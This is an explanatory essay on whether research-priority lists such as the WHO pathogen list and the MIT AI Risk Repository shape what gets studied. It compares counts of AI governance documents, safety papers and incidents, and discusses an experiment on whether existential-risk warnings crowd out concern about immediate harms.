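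Research priorities seem to have been most likely to get studied when someone with money or staff took responsibility for them. In an extreme case, a research network for children's emergency medicine set priorities in 2015, and studies at multiple hospitals have since addressed most of them, according to *Refreshing the paediatric emergency medicine research priorities across the UK and Ireland*. But the network also ran research, and the paper acknowledges that the professionals involved may have had agendas of their own. Some of the priorities may have been topics they were going to study anyway. The MIT team, by contrast, neither awards grants nor runs laboratories that could take up the entries in its repository.

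### Diseases and families of viruses

The World Health Organization keeps a list of diseases that could cause epidemics and lack vaccines or treatments. Funding did follow this list. The Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations, an international vaccine fund, started work in 2017 and took its first targets (MERS, Lassa fever and Nipah) from it. But the Ebola epidemic of 2014–2016 had prompted governments and donors to create both the list and the fund, so some of this money might well have gone to the same diseases without a list.

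In 2024, the organization switched to setting priorities mainly by pathogen family instead of by single disease, with its scientists assessing more than 1,600 pathogens. Work on one virus can help against an undiscovered relative, as research on MERS vaccines did when Covid-19 appeared. Using families also leaves less room for gaps like the one Covid-19 fell into in Britain's risk assessment.

Laboratories still can't tell from the broader entries which virus to study, so the new scheme also includes prototype pathogens, which researchers can use as models for the rest of a family. A funder of AI research could similarly choose leaks of email addresses, which are easy to test, as the model for all the ways a chatbot might reveal private information. That choice would be good only if remedies for leaked email addresses also worked for leaked medical details.

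### What AI laws and papers cover

For AI, researchers have mostly used the MIT taxonomy to measure where attention goes. *Mapping the AI Governance Landscape* (April 2026), from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), reports that researchers mapped more than 1,000 governance documents, such as laws, bills and standards, to categories that include the MIT subdomains. CSET collects the documents.

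According to the MIT AI Risk Initiative, the subdomains that appear in the most documents are security vulnerabilities, governance failure, lack of capability or robustness, privacy, and lack of transparency. AI welfare, multi-agent risks, the devaluation of human effort, power centralization, and environmental harm appear in the fewest.

A language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, sorted the documents. CSET reports that the team chose it for a 2025 pilot after comparing five models with six human reviewers on six documents. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Governance Map*, an earlier version of the results, says that the model does not classify "governance failure" accurately enough for anyone to rely on that subdomain's high position. The documents are mostly proposals from the US federal government, and a bill that Congress never passed counts as much as a law in force.

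*Most AI Governance Doesn't Govern* reaches a similar result on economic and social risks. It scores 21 laws, voluntary frameworks and other instruments on 29 kinds of risk, from 0 for no mention to 3 for rules with enforcement. The average is 0.64, and economic and societal risks score close to zero. The scores are one author's judgements, but they don't depend on the same language model.

*Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) covers papers on generative AI that five leading companies and six American universities published between January 2020 and March 2025. It classes 1,178 of them as safety and reliability research. The companies' safety work increasingly focused on training models to behave as intended and testing them before release.

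They also searched all the generative AI papers for words related to high-risk uses and problems, such as medicine, finance, misinformation and persuasion. Only 4% of company papers and 6% of university papers matched. After dividing credit for each paper among its authors' institutions, they counted 8 company papers and 53 university papers on misinformation, but 24 and 28 on accuracy. None of the papers on how AI influences behaviour covered addiction or users' relationships with chatbots.

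The figures of 4% and 6% are shares of all generative AI papers, not just of safety research. Safety and reliability research makes up only 16% of the companies' output and 12% of the universities'. Strauss and colleagues could count only what companies publish, and a company might study addiction among its users without publishing the results.

In *Brainrot*, Chalkidis and Søgaard (2026) found the same gap in a newer count. They searched the titles and abstracts of about 18,000 papers from the leading technical AI conferences of 2025. More than 2,000 were about AI safety, but only ten of those dealt with threats to users' thinking or mental health. Two of the ten were about addiction, and none was about deskilling, the loss of abilities that people stop practising because AI does the work.

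Chalkidis and Søgaard suggest several reasons, though they say their explanation rests heavily on their own perception. Companies have to obey existing laws and want products that customers trust. Violent or sexual content is easier to detect than a slow decline in someone's judgement, and researchers can publish faster on easier problems. Academics also tend to follow the companies' lead. Chalkidis and Søgaard's count covers technical conferences, while psychologists who study dependence on chatbots usually publish elsewhere.

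*Whose Safety?* (Silva and Oduro, 2026) is the largest count, covering 69,290 papers from ten conferences. Safety research rose from 0.5% of papers in 2020 to 6.4% in 2025 and overtook research on AI ethics. Only 8 of the 2,182 safety papers mention race. By contrast, Chalkidis and Søgaard found that one of the main topics of safety research is discrimination and hate speech.

The two counts disagree mostly because they separate safety from ethics differently. Silva and Oduro had a language model assign each paper to a single class and defined discrimination as part of ethics, so a paper about racial bias would seldom count as safety research. They argue that the field itself draws this line and treats racial harm as the lesser concern. Publication patterns offer some support for a divide, since 55% of the papers that focus on race appeared at three ethics conferences that account for only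 2.5% of all the papers.

| What people counted | Most attention | Least attention |
|---|---|---|
| Governance documents (MIT AI Risk Initiative) | Security vulnerabilities, governance failure (unreliable), robustness, privacy, transparency | AI welfare, multi-agent risks, devaluation of human effort, power centralization, environmental harm |
| Safety topics at technical conferences (Chalkidis and Søgaard) | False information, discrimination and hate speech | Users' thinking and mental health |
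| High-risk topics in company papers (Strauss and colleagues) | Accuracy | Copyright |

### Why a low count may not be a mistake

Power centralization looks like the clearest case of neglect, but existing laws may address it more than counts of AI governance documents suggest. The experts surveyed by Saeri and colleagues ranked it fourth for severity and picked it second most often as a top concern, yet few of the collected governance documents cover it. The MIT AI Risk Initiative explains that the collection includes only documents that directly and substantively address AI. This can exclude general laws that also reduce AI risks, such as competition law that limits the power of AI companies or environmental law that limits pollution from data centres. A country where such laws are strong might need few new laws specific to AI.

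The number of documents is also a poor measure of how much protection people have. One enforceable privacy law could do more than fifty bills that mention privacy. A research funder would want to know what the next study is likely to find and whether anyone would use the answer. Ten papers on mental health may be far too few, but comparing that count with the number on false information can't establish this, because the two problems may need very different amounts of research.

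Comparing papers with reported incidents seems more promising, but the incident counts disagree. In the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker*, malicious actors account for 35% of incidents, mostly through fraud, scams or targeted manipulation (about 27% of all incidents). *RiskNet* (2026), a collection of incidents from the news, uses the same subdomains but puts this category at 12%, behind lack of capability or robustness (20%) and cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm (18%). A funder who wanted research to match incidents would rank fraud first using the *AI Incident Tracker* and third using *RiskNet*.

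*Introducing the AI Risk Navigator* (Michaels, Saeri and Slattery, 2026) presents a website that shows risks, incidents and governance documents side by side. It suggests that researchers use the site to find risks with many papers and few incidents, or the reverse, but cautions that each incident has only one domain even when it involves several. Researchers may have overstudied a risk with many papers and few incidents, but they may also have helped to prevent it, or it may not have had time to happen.

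### Whether one AI risk crowds out another

Some critics say that warnings about human extinction draw attention away from harms that AI already causes. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) tested this in online experiments with 10,800 people. Participants read news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic risk, described its immediate effects on society, or emphasized its benefits. The headlines about catastrophe made participants more concerned about catastrophic risks, but no less concerned about immediate harms such as bias, misinformation and job losses. Overall, participants worried more about the immediate harms than about catastrophe.

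The researchers decided who read which headlines, so this is much stronger evidence of cause and effect than any of the counts. The blog post *Worries About AI Are Usually Complements Not Substitutes* adds that Hoes called existential risk "sci-fi doom" when announcing the paper, so any bias she had would probably have worked against the result. The University of Zurich quotes her more careful conclusion that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of present ones. The experiment used only a few headlines, so it can't show the effect of years of news coverage.

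The result goes against the "finite pool of worry" theory, which holds that people have a limited capacity for concern, so a new fear pushes out an old one. The Covid-19 pandemic provided a natural test of this theory. News coverage and online discussion of climate change shrank when the pandemic began, but surveys generally did not find the fall in worry that the theory predicts. Attention seems to be more limited than concern. For example, someone who learns that AI can break into computers may reasonably worry more about both fraud and loss of control.

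Campaigns have limited budgets, so the people who run them have to choose which messages to pay for. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue that warnings of extinction have not mobilized the public for long, and that concern rises more when messages describe lost jobs, damaged relationships and mental health problems. They tested messages on 1,063 people. Even if extinction warnings don't reduce anyone's concern about jobs, a campaign that spends its whole budget on them has no money left for advertisements about jobs.

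Researchers' time and grants are limited in the same way, but the field's total supply of both can grow. The ten conferences in Silva and Oduro's count accepted 6,946 papers in 2020 and 20,160 in 2025. A topic with 350 papers in both years would have fallen from 5% of the total to 1.7%, which would look like crowding out even though the amount of work had not changed.

Strauss and colleagues make the best case that some crowding out has happened inside companies. They found that corporate attention to bias had waned while work on alignment and testing grew, and they blame both commercial incentives and a philosophy centred on existential risk. But they also note that Google DeepMind may be publishing less for competitive reasons. Published papers alone therefore don't show whether a company stopped studying bias or only stopped publishing its work on it. To find out, someone would have to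 track individual researchers and budgets to see whether people who once studied bias moved to alignment, or whether companies hired new people for that work.

### What AI catalogues have changed so far

There is very little direct evidence that a catalogue has changed which AI risks people study. The MIT AI Risk Initiative reports more than 360 citations and 370,000 website users, and gives examples of companies and researchers who have used its work, but it doesn't name a funding call whose topics came from its repository. Citations can't substitute for that evidence, for the same reason as in conservation.

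The clearest use of these lists so far is as checklists for judging other documents. Coggins and colleagues chose the repository for their audit of OpenAI's safety framework because it was recent, thorough and apparently credible among people who work on AI safety. *Regulating AI* (2026) used the repository's 24 categories to compare the risks that US state committees discuss with those in the research literature. The AI Incident Database includes the MIT taxonomy as one way to classify incidents.

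People who use a catalogue this way can overlook what it omits. *Systemization of Knowledge (SoK)* (2026) reviewed research on AI safety for people under 18. It tried to sort protective measures into the 23 subcategories of MIT's companion taxonomy of mitigations, and risks into a separate list of 84 made for young people. Some of the measures and risks fitted neither scheme properly. The reviewers noticed because they were reading the studies. Someone who only counted the studies in each category would have had no reason to suspect that anything was missing, much like the students who saw a fault tree without its ignition branch.

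Lists also appear to influence what researchers argue for. Chalkidis and Søgaard used the MIT taxonomy to set out the recognized areas of AI risk before arguing that the field overlooks deskilling and addiction. But they also drew on public debate and on studies of people who rely on chatbots, so they might have made the same case without the taxonomy. The researchers in Staley's interviews used Top 10 lists in much the same way.

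Michaels and colleagues say that Coefficient Giving funded work on their website. That grant made the catalogue easier to search, but did not pay for research on a risk chosen from it.

A foundation could collect better evidence fairly cheaply. Some British research charities already have a box on their application forms to tick if a proposal addresses a listed priority. A foundation could also ask when applicants began planning the study, which would help separate those who followed the list from those who merely cited it.

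A foundation could learn more about how its list affects research by choosing some of the entries at random. Suppose its staff want to publish 20 priorities and have 20 candidates of about equal merit for the last ten places. They could draw ten by lottery, then compare the number of new projects on those ten and the ten left out over the next few years. With only ten topics in each group, the comparison would detect only a large effect. Several foundations could pool their results to get a clearer answer.
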